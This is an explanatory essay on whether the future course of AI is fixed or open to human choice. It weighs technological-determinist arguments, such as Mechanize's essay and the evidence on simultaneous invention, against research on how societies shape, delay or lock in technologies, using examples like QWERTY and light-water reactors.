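# Is the Future Course of AI Fixed or Open? The Arguments, and How Expert Assessments Handle the Uncertainty

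## What it means to call AI's future fixed or open

The trajectory of artificial intelligence (AI) covers what AI systems can do, when they become able to do it, who builds them, how they spread and what effects they have. People who build or study AI disagree about how much anyone can change this trajectory. Some think it is fixed, meaning that it would be much the same whatever governments, companies and societies chose. Others think it is open, meaning that choices people could realistically make would change it in important ways.

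The essay *The future of AI is already written* (2025) presents one of the strongest versions of the fixed view, arguing that physical constraints and economics mean "the future course of civilization has already been fixed". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review written for governments, conclude that the trajectory "is not fixed" and that developers, governments, institutions and communities will shape it. On the same page they call it "deeply uncertain", which describes the limits of what experts know and is a separate matter from whether people can change the trajectory.

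### The basic terms

Most of the dispute concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as chatbots that write, translate and program, rather than software that only plays chess or ranks search results. Developers train these models by feeding them enormous amounts of text, images or other data. When a model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it (its weights), and this continues until the model has picked up the patterns in the data. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, after which developers refine the model for particular uses. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Bengio and colleagues report that the amount used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

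A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks on which researchers compare models. Benchmarks become less useful over time because models eventually score close to 100%, and a model may have seen the questions during training. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore measure the time horizon of AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal with little supervision. The time horizon is the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a two-hour time horizon can do what takes a person two hours, however long the agent itself takes. On METR's 170 software and research tasks, the best systems of 2025 had time horizons of about two and a half hours at 50% success and only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%. Time horizons have since lengthened, with a doubling time of four to seven months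 according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

A forecast states how likely an outcome is, so anyone can later score it against what happens. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would reach 75% accuracy by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. The United Nations panel put the best score on the benchmark's first three tiers at 88% in 2026.

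A conditional forecast states what would happen if some event or policy came about. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists to forecast US economic growth. Their typical forecast for 2050 was 2.5% a year unconditionally and 3.5% if AI progress up to 2030 is "rapid". A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, and planners usually don't assign it a probability. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes its scenarios as tools for exploring uncertainty and testing policy, and warns readers not to take them as predictions.

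### Four parts of a trajectory

"The trajectory of AI" includes which capabilities arrive, when they arrive, what form they take, who has them, and how they affect society. A person can consistently think that some of these are fixed and others are open.

The fixed view is most plausible as a claim about which capabilities arrive. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems. If either company had stayed out, the other would still have reached that score that month. The example is weaker evidence about the effect of a choice that would have bound both companies, because they share methods, suppliers and much of their research literature.

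Timing depends on inputs that people can withhold. Bengio and colleagues note that companies may sharply cut spending on compute if it fails to bring in revenue, which would slow growth in training compute. So even a capability that is certain to arrive could arrive years later than it otherwise would have.

Even when a capability is inevitable, its form and ownership can remain open. Mechanical refrigeration was coming to homes either way, but household refrigerators could have burned natural gas. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes their electric motors to the electric power industry's influence over consumers decades ago. In AI, a developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, or keep them private and sell access. The capability is the same in both cases, but only the developer that keeps the weights private can watch for misuse and cut off a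 customer. The location of computing power also matters. The United Nations panel estimates that the United States holds 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%, which leaves most countries dependent on systems they cannot build or inspect.

Social effects are the furthest removed from the technology, because people make decisions at each of the steps the panel traces from the technology to access, adoption, diffusion across firms and countries, and finally economic outcomes. The panel's clearest evidence is a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary AI chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, and those whose AI tutor gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed,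 but the tutor's design reduced this effect. Because the researchers assigned the tools at random, the difference between the two AI groups comes from the designers' choices.

The panel also compares countries, but this evidence is weaker. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show effects near zero. The panel interprets this as one technology producing different outcomes under different institutions. Karger and colleagues describe the Danish study differently, saying it found similar declines among young workers but could not strongly link them to firms' use of AI. If that is right, the two countries may not differ much, and something other than AI may explain part of the decline in both.

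### Caused, predictable, insensitive to choice

Calling the future of AI "determined" can mean at least three things. The first is that earlier events cause it. Almost anyone can accept this, and it does not support the fixed view, because human choices are among those events. The second is that the future is predictable, so someone with the available information could foresee what will happen. Something can be caused without being predictable, as with the weather, which physics governs even though forecasters cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next year. The third is that the future is insensitive to choice, so the outcome would be roughly the same even if people decided differently.

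To call AI's path fixed is to claim that it would change little if people made different choices. Technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it, is mostly a claim of the same kind.

Someone can reject insensitivity without believing that all futures are equally likely. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, by the technology researcher danah boyd (2024), argues that the counter to determinism is not indeterminism, because some futures are likelier than others and interventions shift the odds. Chemotherapy, one of boyd's examples, makes some outcomes more likely and others less, but no responsible doctor promises a particular result. Laws also shift the odds, often with results their sponsors did not intend. AI's path can therefore be open even if policies meant to change it fail or backfire.

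A claim that AI's future is insensitive to choices must also specify whose choices and which ones. A single company that stops training new models may change little if its competitors carry on, while an agreement covering all of them might change a lot. The date also matters. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, argued in remarks published by the United Nations (2026) that without common rules, governments and the public lose influence over the result as AI progresses. If he is right, a path can be open now and close later. Social scientists call this general phenomenon path dependence, in which later outcomes depend on early, sometimes accidental events that become hard to reverse.

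Since predictability and sensitivity to choice are separate properties, they combine in four ways.

| | Experts can predict it | Experts cannot predict it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed: realistic choices would not change it much** | Model weights stay in circulation once a developer has published them, because nobody can recall the copies | Whether today's training methods have a technical ceiling, and where it lies |
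| **Open: realistic choices would change it** | Providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will report serious incidents, because lawmakers decided that they must | How many people will have jobs in 2050 |

The ceiling on training methods, if there is one, is fixed, but researchers have yet to find it. A government can pay for experiments that would reveal it but cannot change it by law. Incident reporting in the EU is easy to foresee, yet it results entirely from a decision that could have gone differently. An open matter can also become fixed, as with the published weights, which the developer was free to keep private until the day of release.

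Wide disagreement among experts about 2030 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that policy has much influence, because the experts may be disagreeing about a limit on AI progress that policy cannot change. Similarly, a confident forecast does not show that policy is powerless, because the forecaster's confidence may rest partly on a correct guess about what governments will do.

### Measuring openness

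Statistics offers a way to put a number on the distinction. Let Y be an outcome, such as the year in which some capability arrives, and let A be the policy that governments adopt. The variance of Y, written Var(Y), measures how spread out the possible outcomes are: it is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. E means "the average of", and the vertical bar means "given". The law of total variance then states:

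Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|A)] + Var(E[Y|A])

E[Var(Y|A)] is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain, on average, if we knew which policy governments would adopt. Var(E[Y|A]) is the variance of the average outcome across policies, which is the part of the uncertainty due to the choice of policy. Its share of the total uncertainty is a rough measure of how open the future is.

Suppose that two policies are equally likely. Under a permissive policy the capability arrives on average in 2030, and under a restrictive one in 2034, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. The average variance within policies is therefore 5², or 25. Each policy's mean is 2 years from the overall mean of 2032, so the variance between policies is 2², or 4. The total variance is 29, and policy accounts for 4/29 of it, or about 14%.

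The 14% share can mislead by making the path look nearly fixed. The restrictive policy still delays arrival by four years on average, which may be plenty of time to prepare. The share also depends on which two policies are compared. If both are mild, or much alike, it will be small however open the path is. If a drastic policy that pushed the average arrival to 2050 replaced the restrictive one, the variance between policies would be 100, the total 125 and policy's share 80%, with no change in the technology.

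The share also depends on how likely each policy is, because a policy that politicians probably won't adopt adds little to the uncertainty, even if it would do some good. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study by Karger and colleagues, reports that economists expected a large worker-retraining programme to raise the labour force participation rate among American adults by one percentage point in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. They gave the programme only a 10% chance of adoption. Those two numbers give a between-policy variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 1², or 0.09, which is a standard deviation of 0.3 of a percentage point.

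Ignorance also lowers policy's share. If better research cut the standard deviation within each policy from 5 years to 2, the share in the original example would rise from 14% to 50%, even though the restrictive policy would still cause the same four-year delay. The effect in years is therefore worth reporting alongside the share.

The formula has two further limits. It measures only differences between averages, so a policy that removes the most dangerous extremes without changing the expected date would score zero. The averages must also reflect what each policy would cause, and a simple comparison of strict and lax periods may not show this. If governments restrict AI because it is advancing quickly, the comparison could make restriction look like a cause of speed.

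Karger and colleagues decomposed the variance in real forecasts by the pace of AI progress rather than by policy. Most of the experts' disagreement about long-run economic outcomes lay within the progress scenarios, meaning that experts who imagined equally capable AI still expected different economies. This supports treating capabilities and social effects as separate parts of the trajectory, but it doesn't show how much of the difference any policy could account for.

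### Who writes the international assessments

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on general-purpose AI and its risks. Governments initiated it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 100 experts help produce it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UN panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is a group of 40 experts serving in a personal capacity. The General Assembly established it in 2025 to assess the evidence without prescribing policy. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026) announcement of its preliminary one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries that analyses economic and social policy. Its paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues,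 2026) presents the four scenarios that the Safety Report draws on.

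## The argument that technology follows a fixed path

Mechanize is a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. In October 2025 its founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, published *The future of AI is already written*, an unusually blunt case that technology follows a fixed path. They argue that people discover technologies rather than design them. Each technology depends on earlier ones, inventors reach it soon after those exist, and societies that have never met end up with much the same tools. In their view, countries that refuse a technology with a large economic or military advantage fall behind, so attempts to stop it only delay it. They conclude that someone will build AI that can do every job, because it would offer an enormous advantage.

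The essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers, so its conclusion is convenient for Mechanize. But most of the argument is much older than the company, and researchers have tested parts of it.

### What has to come before what

In his 1967 essay *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner gave the classic version of the argument that technology follows a fixed path. He thought technology develops in a sequence because inventors depend on the knowledge, skills and materials of their time. For example, nobody could have built a telescope before people learned to grind lenses. As evidence, he pointed to simultaneous inventions, the rarity of inventions far ahead of their time, and how predictable technical progress often is. But he thought technology drove society most strongly in a particular historical period, when capitalism had released technical change and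 institutions for controlling it were still weak.

Prerequisites limit the order of invention without fixing it. If five inventions each require electricity and nothing else, they can arrive in 120 different orders. Drago, the co-founder of another AI start-up, makes this point about computer security in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay. Tools for attacking computers and tools for defending them draw on similar knowledge, and engineers don't have to build the attacking tools first.

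Part of the dispute comes from people using "determinism" for different claims. The political scientist Bruce Bimber separated three of them in 1990:

- **Norm-based:** technology dominates a society because its members have come to value efficiency and productivity above other things.
- **Unintended consequences:** technology has effects that the people who adopted it neither foresaw nor control.
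- **Nomological:** the laws of nature, together with existing technology, lead to one course of development whatever people believe or want.

Bimber thought that only the nomological claim deserved to be called technological determinism. Barnett and colleagues' argument needs a claim close to it, because they say humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now". But they explain this partly by economic incentives, which are affected by a society's laws and values. *Human agency at stake* agrees with them that automation is inevitable, but objects that they simply assume society must put economic advantage first.

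The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is easier to defend. He proposes that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. He does not specify when this will happen or in what order. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find similar caution in Bostrom's 2009 work on a "posthuman" future. That future depends on current technological trends continuing and on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, being feasible. Bostrom considered both conditions likely but not certain. Someone can accept both the conjecture and these judgments and still think that the course of the next fifty years is open.

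### Simultaneous invention

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. When two people make the same discovery independently, the world would still have had it if only one of them had made it.

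The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected such cases in 1922. AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, puts the total at 148. According to Kelly (2010), the cases date from 1420 to 1901. Kelly also quotes the pair's question about one of them: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" The question assumes that the railroad and electric motors already exist, so answering yes would not show that they were inevitable too.

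In 1961 Robert K. Merton, a founder of the sociology of science, went further. He argued that all discoveries are potentially "multiples", which several people make independently, and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. According to Brooke, a historian of science, Merton explained these exceptions as forestalled multiples, in which rivals were working towards the same result but stopped when somebody else published it. This is plausible, because scientists work hard to be first. It also makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, because even a discovery made only once can be explained as a forestalled multiple. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes a passage in which Merton called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible".

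Merton's collection contained 264 multiples, and the psychologist Dean Simonton later found 1,434. None of these lists includes the discoveries people made only once, or the possible discoveries nobody made, so we can't use them to calculate what share of discoveries are multiples.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the number of people who independently make each possible discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, with an average of one. Then nobody makes about 37% of the possible discoveries, exactly one person makes another 37%, and two or more people make the remaining 26%. Historians would see only the 63% that somebody made, and about 42% of those would be multiples, made independently by more than one person. With so many examples, historians could conclude that discovery is inevitable, even though more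 than a third of the possible discoveries were never made.

New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of innovation research, covers studies that measure how often researchers independently work on the same thing. In structural biology, researchers normally submit each finished protein model to a shared database before publication, which lets economists see when two teams were working on the same protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that rivals beat them to about 2.5% of their projects. The rate for American patents is far lower. The patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications.

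These rates allow a rough estimate of how long an idea would have gone unpublished if its discoverer had given up. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea is p each year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is (1 − p)²⁰. With p at 2% to 3%, that is between 54% and 67%, so the average paper would probably stay unwritten for two decades. With p at 10%, which the review uses as a trial value for important papers, the chance falls to 12%. The calculation assumes that p stays constant, but p might rise as more people notice the gap or fall as researchers move on to other problems.

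The 10% is a guess, but important problems do attract more competitors. The most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. New Things Under the Sun concludes that the major discoveries would have been made anyway, but that many minor ones might not have been. This conclusion is weakest for ideas whose importance wasn't apparent beforehand, because few people search for them.

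This supports the part of the Mechanize argument that most needs support. AI that can do any job is a goal whose value is obvious in advance, and several rich companies are pursuing it. The route to that goal has depended more on particular decisions. Drago points out that most people inside OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to succeed, yet the decision to release it led to the current investment boom. OpenAI began as a non-profit, with a billion-dollar pledge from donors who did not expect a return.

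Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to test Merton's claim on a large scale, using citation data from more than 40 million journal articles. They scored each article with the disruption index:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the article but not its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. A high D suggests that the article has displaced the work it built on. Li and colleagues took 12,564 influential articles with high scores and counted those that displaced the same earlier paper as multiples. A few earlier papers had many successors and most had few, a much more uneven pattern than the Poisson model predicts. They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

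That conclusion goes further than the data support. The sample includes only breakthroughs that happened, so, like the older lists, it can't identify those that could have happened but didn't. Two papers that displace the same predecessor also may not be independent. One of the study's examples is the double helix of DNA, which Watson and Crick described in 1953, as did Franklin and Gosling in a separate paper. But Watson and Crick had used Franklin's X-ray data. Li and colleagues themselves say that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when breakthroughs happen.

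Merton was also more careful than many people who cite him. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he says that inevitability holds only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who solved a problem but seldom know how many capable people tried and failed. He wrote that if funders reduced the number of people working on a problem, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He was arguing against giving only one or a few grants per problem, but the same reasoning implies that a government could slow a line of research by reducing the number of people working on it.

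### Societies that never met

Barnett and colleagues argue that there is often only one efficient solution to a problem. Their example is the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had been developing separately for over 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519. Both had irrigation, cities on rectangular grids, the number zero, currency, tax bureaucracies and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues compare this to the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, which evolved separately into much the same design.

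One of the biggest differences that a list of similarities leaves out is the use of the wheel. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The usual explanation is that they had no animals suited to pulling a cart. Drago rejects this because people can push wheelbarrows and because the Incas used llamas only as pack animals. The explanation may still be right, since a cart is much less useful without an ox or a horse. But if so, whether an entire branch of technology was worth having depended on the local animals, and for thousands of years two civilisations did not develop the same technologies in the same order.

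A determinist can reply that the wheel reached Mexico in the end. The critic in *Human agency at stake* makes the same argument about other delayed inventions. Cornelis Drebbel built a submarine in 1620, but the industry needed to sustain it didn't exist, and almost two centuries passed before anyone used submarines in combat. On this view, accident affects how long societies diverge but not whether they eventually converge. Drago objects that a prediction without a deadline can never fail, because its defenders can always say that too little time has passed.

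Separations caused by war are better documented. New Things Under the Sun describes a study of scientists cut off from each other by the First World War. Their citations to papers from the other side fell by 85% from prewar levels. The two sides' paper titles became less alike each year that the war lasted and did not fully converge again afterwards. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up whole areas that Americans had barely touched. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned how much work Soviet researchers had done on similar problems.

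So the work of researchers who lose contact does diverge, and within years rather than millennia. It is less clear whether they would have missed each other's most important results. When Soviet mathematics became available to Americans, neither the total number of mathematics papers nor the citations to them changed much, which suggests that either the biggest ideas had already spread between the two sides or both sides had found them independently.

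### Competition between societies

Even if an invention is inevitable, its adoption may not be. *On Technological Determinism* (2015), by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, proposes a mechanism that would lead from one to the other, called military–economic adaptationism. Societies differ in their technologies and institutions, and some combinations produce more wealth or military power. Societies without them lose wars, markets and influence unless they copy their rivals. Over time the surviving societies come to resemble one another, even if nobody wanted that result. Japan's rulers, for example, restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, until American warships forced the country open in the 1850s. Within a generation Japan had built railways, introduced conscription and abolished the samurai class.

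The mechanism works like natural selection, so its strength depends on the size of the advantage and the intensity of the competition. If adopters of a technology grow s percentage points a year faster than refusers, their size relative to the refusers doubles in about 70/s years. A ten-point advantage makes the doubling time about seven years, while a one-point advantage makes it about 70, long enough that a society could refuse the technology for a lifetime without being overwhelmed.

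Dafoe acknowledges such limits himself. He argues that determinist accounts and constructivist accounts, which stress how people shape technology, can each be right under particular conditions, especially at different scales of analysis. For example, competition may decide whether the world's armies use gunpowder over several centuries but have little influence on which rifle one army buys.

Barnett and colleagues explain apparent exceptions by the size of a technology's advantage. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were adequate substitutes, but many built nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. Human cloning has been feasible for only about a generation, and any competitive benefit would take decades or centuries to appear. These explanations are reasonable, but Drago notes that they narrow the claim from technologies in general to those with a decisive advantage.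 He also notes that the argument is circular if the only sign of a decisive advantage is that people adopted the technology. Determinists could avoid this by specifying in advance how large a decisive advantage must be, which the Mechanize essay does not do. Drago's other example, renewable energy, had no cost advantage over fossil fuels until governments and investors paid to develop it, which shows that people can create a substitute as well as wait for one.

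In *Water Above the Ocean*, a blogger replying to this argument calls technological determinism "obviously correct, at least as defined", and accepts that growing rice rather than wheat, or farming with ploughs rather than hoes, shaped whole societies. But technological pressure can take a very long time to change a society. Thailand still has a powerful king, and the Amish still decline much of modern technology. The Amish are a weak example because they live inside a country whose army and economy use the technologies they refuse. A country that refused advanced AI would have no such protection unless an ally provided it.

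The intensity of competition can also change. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that the Mechanize essay ignores the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together. Dafoe's mechanism depends on competition between rivals, so an agreement that they could verify and enforce would weaken it.

Beliefs about rivals can drive a technology's development even when those beliefs are wrong. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) recounts how the Manhattan Project began. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium. The letter helped to start the project, although Germany never mounted a sustained effort of its own. Fisher and Severini see a similar loop in AI, where the belief that it will transform society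 creates pressure to develop it first.

The belief also affects lawmakers. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, quotes NVIDIA executive William Dally as saying that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that attempts to pause AI were unfeasible. MIT Technology Review warned in 1998 that if everyone thinks a technological trend is inescapable, it probably will be. Unlike the limits set by physics, that kind of inevitability would disappear if enough people stopped believing in it.

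### From capable machines to full automation

In the last step of the Mechanize argument, Barnett and colleagues move from what machines can do to how people will use them. They think that in virtually every job, AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that assists them, and they use cleaning as an example. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be there, so human time limits how many rooms get cleaned, while robots that need no worker can clean a thousand rooms at once.

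Drago thinks assisting tools could stay competitive with autonomous agents. In October 2025 he argued that the tools were already producing value while agents were still unreliable. He also expected tools for individuals to have more customers, and therefore to improve and become cheaper faster, as solar panels did. The first argument is getting weaker as the time horizons of AI agents lengthen. The second could still hold for a time, but Drago worries that the market for assisting tools will shrink if too many customers lose their jobs first.

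A better objection is that some jobs will not go to whoever can do them most cheaply. Parents may want a human teacher for their children, and a legislature can require a human judge. The blogger in *Water Above the Ocean* expects the Teamsters union to fight self-driving cars and the American Medical Association to keep work in doctors' hands, and expects people to die because of the delay. Foreign competition would put strong pressure on some restrictions and little on others. A country that bans robot judges loses little trade, but one that bans automated factories could lose most of its manufacturing. Virtually all jobs would be fully automated only if the pressure were strong enough to overcome both kinds of restriction.

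A narrower question is whether individual engineers can change the course of technology. The Mechanize founders say their only real choice is whether to speed up automation or wait for others to do it. Drago replies that talent is scarce enough for individual decisions to matter, and cites a researcher who refused a billion-dollar offer from Meta. The refusal mattered to Meta, but when a scarce researcher leaves one project for a rival, the move affects who wins more than what gets built.

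### How people shape technology

Since the 1980s, most scholars who study technology and society have rejected strong determinism. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out an alternative, the social construction of technology, in 1984, and the bicycle became its best-known case. Athletic young men found the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s fast and excitingly dangerous, while many women and older riders considered it unsafe. Pinch and Bijker use the term interpretive flexibility for the way different groups saw different problems in the same machine and so wanted different designs. The air-filled tyre began as a cure for vibration, which racing cyclists did not regard as a problem, but they accepted it after bicycles fitted with it won races. The debate reached what Pinch and Bijker call closure when the groups settled on the low-wheeled bicycle with air-filled tyres.

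Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman collected similar studies in *The Social Shaping of Technology* (1985), including Ruth Schwartz Cowan's history of the electric refrigerator. Technology and Society calls social shaping the dominant view among scholars but notes that it has had little effect on public debate. Even the US senator Bernie Sanders, who wants strong government action on AI, describes AI as a force acting on society from outside.

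These histories are good evidence that engineering efficiency alone does not determine a design, but weaker evidence about whether an invention would have appeared at all. A determinist could point out that the bicycle was invented anyway, and that riders around the world came to use much the same machine. Case studies also have a selection problem, as lists of simultaneous inventions do, because a historian looking for human choices will prefer a technology whose design was disputed.

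Recent critics of determinism tend to accept part of it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) accepts that physical and energy constraints will almost certainly apply to future AI, but objects that determinist scenarios neglect how institutions, interests and the meanings people attach to a technology help shape its path. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) likewise describes technology and society as shaping each other.

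### How much of AI's trajectory the argument covers

The argument is strongest as a prediction of which capabilities will arrive. Many groups are trying to build AI that can do most valuable work. They can see the reward in advance, and each fears that another will build it first. If such AI is feasible and development continues, it will probably arrive. But simultaneous invention and competition can't show that it is feasible, because rivals will also race towards something impossible if they believe it can be done.

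The Mechanize founders largely concede that the timing is not fixed. They say that barriers "only delay the inevitable", but a ten-year delay could determine whether governments have working safety rules, or whether today's workers retire before machines can replace them. Heilbroner's sequence and Bostrom's conjecture set no dates either.

The argument applies to AI's form and ownership only where one option performs much better than the others. Competition would eliminate a very inefficient kind of AI, but it does less to determine which of two kinds prevails when they perform about equally well, or whether a company, a government or the public owns them. The claim that AI that replaces workers will beat AI that assists them is about form, so it depends on the performance gap being large and lasting.

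The argument is weakest on social effects, as Barnett's other writing helps to show. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett gave a 1 in 3 chance that AI would push wages below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. A later Mechanize post argues that most people would still live well because governments already redistribute income on a large scale. That prediction is about taxes and political power, which the order of inventions does not determine. The blogger in *Water Above the Ocean* similarly argues that the British Empire was bound to end at some point, but that how it ended varied. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

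## How societies have blocked, delayed or redirected technologies

Economic pressure and the order of invention leave people room to choose in at least three situations. When two designs could succeed, early users may decide which one everyone ends up using. A society may refuse a technology it could have. Competitors who would rather not race may find a way to hold back together.

### How an early lead can settle a design

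*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which many buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two designs, A and B. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each design becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because its makers learn how to improve it.

Suppose buyers choose between two designs, A and B. Each buyer prefers one of them by 4 units, and every earlier adopter adds 1 unit to a design's value. If A is 3 adopters ahead, a buyer who prefers B still chooses B, because 4 units of preference outweigh 3 units of popularity. Once A leads by 5, even buyers who prefer B choose A. Every later purchase then adds to A's lead, so B never gets another customer, a situation economists call lock-in.

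Until lock-in, each buyer is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. One design gets 5 ahead after an average of 25 buyers (5 × 5), and the two are equally likely to win. If A's supporters preferred it by 8 units instead of 4, B would need a lead of 9 to win them over, and A's chance of taking the market would rise to 9/14, or 64%. An economist who knew every buyer's preferences could predict that one design would take over, but not which one.

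A government that wants B to win can subsidize it cheaply at the start. When A leads by 6, a B supporter gains only 2 units by choosing A, so a subsidy of slightly more than 2 would persuade that buyer to choose B. When A leads by 50, the subsidy would have to exceed 46. But governments know least about a technology's effects when it is easiest to change, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

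The market can also lock in the worse design. Puffert's survey *Path Dependence* reproduces an example in which all buyers have the same preferences. Design A is worth 10 units to the first buyer and gains 1 unit for every ten adoptions. Design B is worth 4 units at first but gains 3 for every ten. Each buyer in turn chooses A because it is worth more at that moment. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 units, while B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it.

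The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that anyone who foresaw this could make money by preventing it. B's manufacturer could sell below cost at first and raise the price once B had become the better product. Puffert replies that people usually can't foresee how much a new technology will improve, so they don't know which design is worth selling at a loss. Lock-in also depends on a technology continuing to gain value as more people use it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, notes that two designs can share the market if the benefits of wider use level off, and that some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as engineers run out of good places for dams.

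The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his typewriter because its typebars kept jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and competitors were starting to sell typewriters that avoided the jamming problem. One rival keyboard had a home row of ten letters that could spell more than 70% of English words. But when touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, teachers taught it on QWERTY. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY too. By the mid-1890s manufacturers were converging on QWERTY, since they could change their keyboards cheaply but typists could not easily relearn their skill.

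David also cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists who switched to the Dvorak keyboard became so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Puffert agrees that the experiments behind the most dramatic claims were dubious, and reports that ergonomic studies found an advantage for Dvorak of 2% to 6% at most. But Liebowitz and Margolis did not address David's explanation of how typing lessons gave QWERTY its lead. The case is therefore poor evidence that markets choose bad designs, but it may still show that a small lead can determine which of two designs of similar quality prevails.

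Sometimes the early lead comes from a government purchase. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled with ordinary water, but Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* recalls that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. In a 1990 study it cites, the economist Robin Cowan attributed light water's success largely to the US Navy, whose heavy investment in light-water reactors for submarines gave them a long head start when electricity companies began to buy reactors. Cowan treated light water as an inferior technology, although this is hard to establish because the alternatives never received as much investment. The Navy chose its reactor deliberately, but for submarines rather than for civilian power stations.

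The available hardware and software may also have delayed or redirected AI research. Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, progressed slowly for decades, partly because ordinary processors ran them slowly. They advanced much faster once researchers began running them on graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers had developed for video games.

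The same chips may also have influenced the design of neural networks. Most chatbots use a transformer, a neural network that processes text in large, regular calculations a GPU can do in parallel. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) shows that transformers are mathematically a special case of graph neural networks, which pass information between connected items. Other graph networks, however, are orders of magnitude slower to train on current hardware. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that a design that runs efficiently attracts more investment, better tools and larger experiments, until its dominance looks inevitable. It acknowledges that this doesn't prove the alternatives were better.

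Software may add to the lock-in. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that AI models, the frameworks for building agents, benchmarks and programmers' skills now reinforce one another, so the tools companies adopt today will influence which kinds of agent they can use later. Coding agents could weaken this effect, because they make it less work to rewrite software for a different system.

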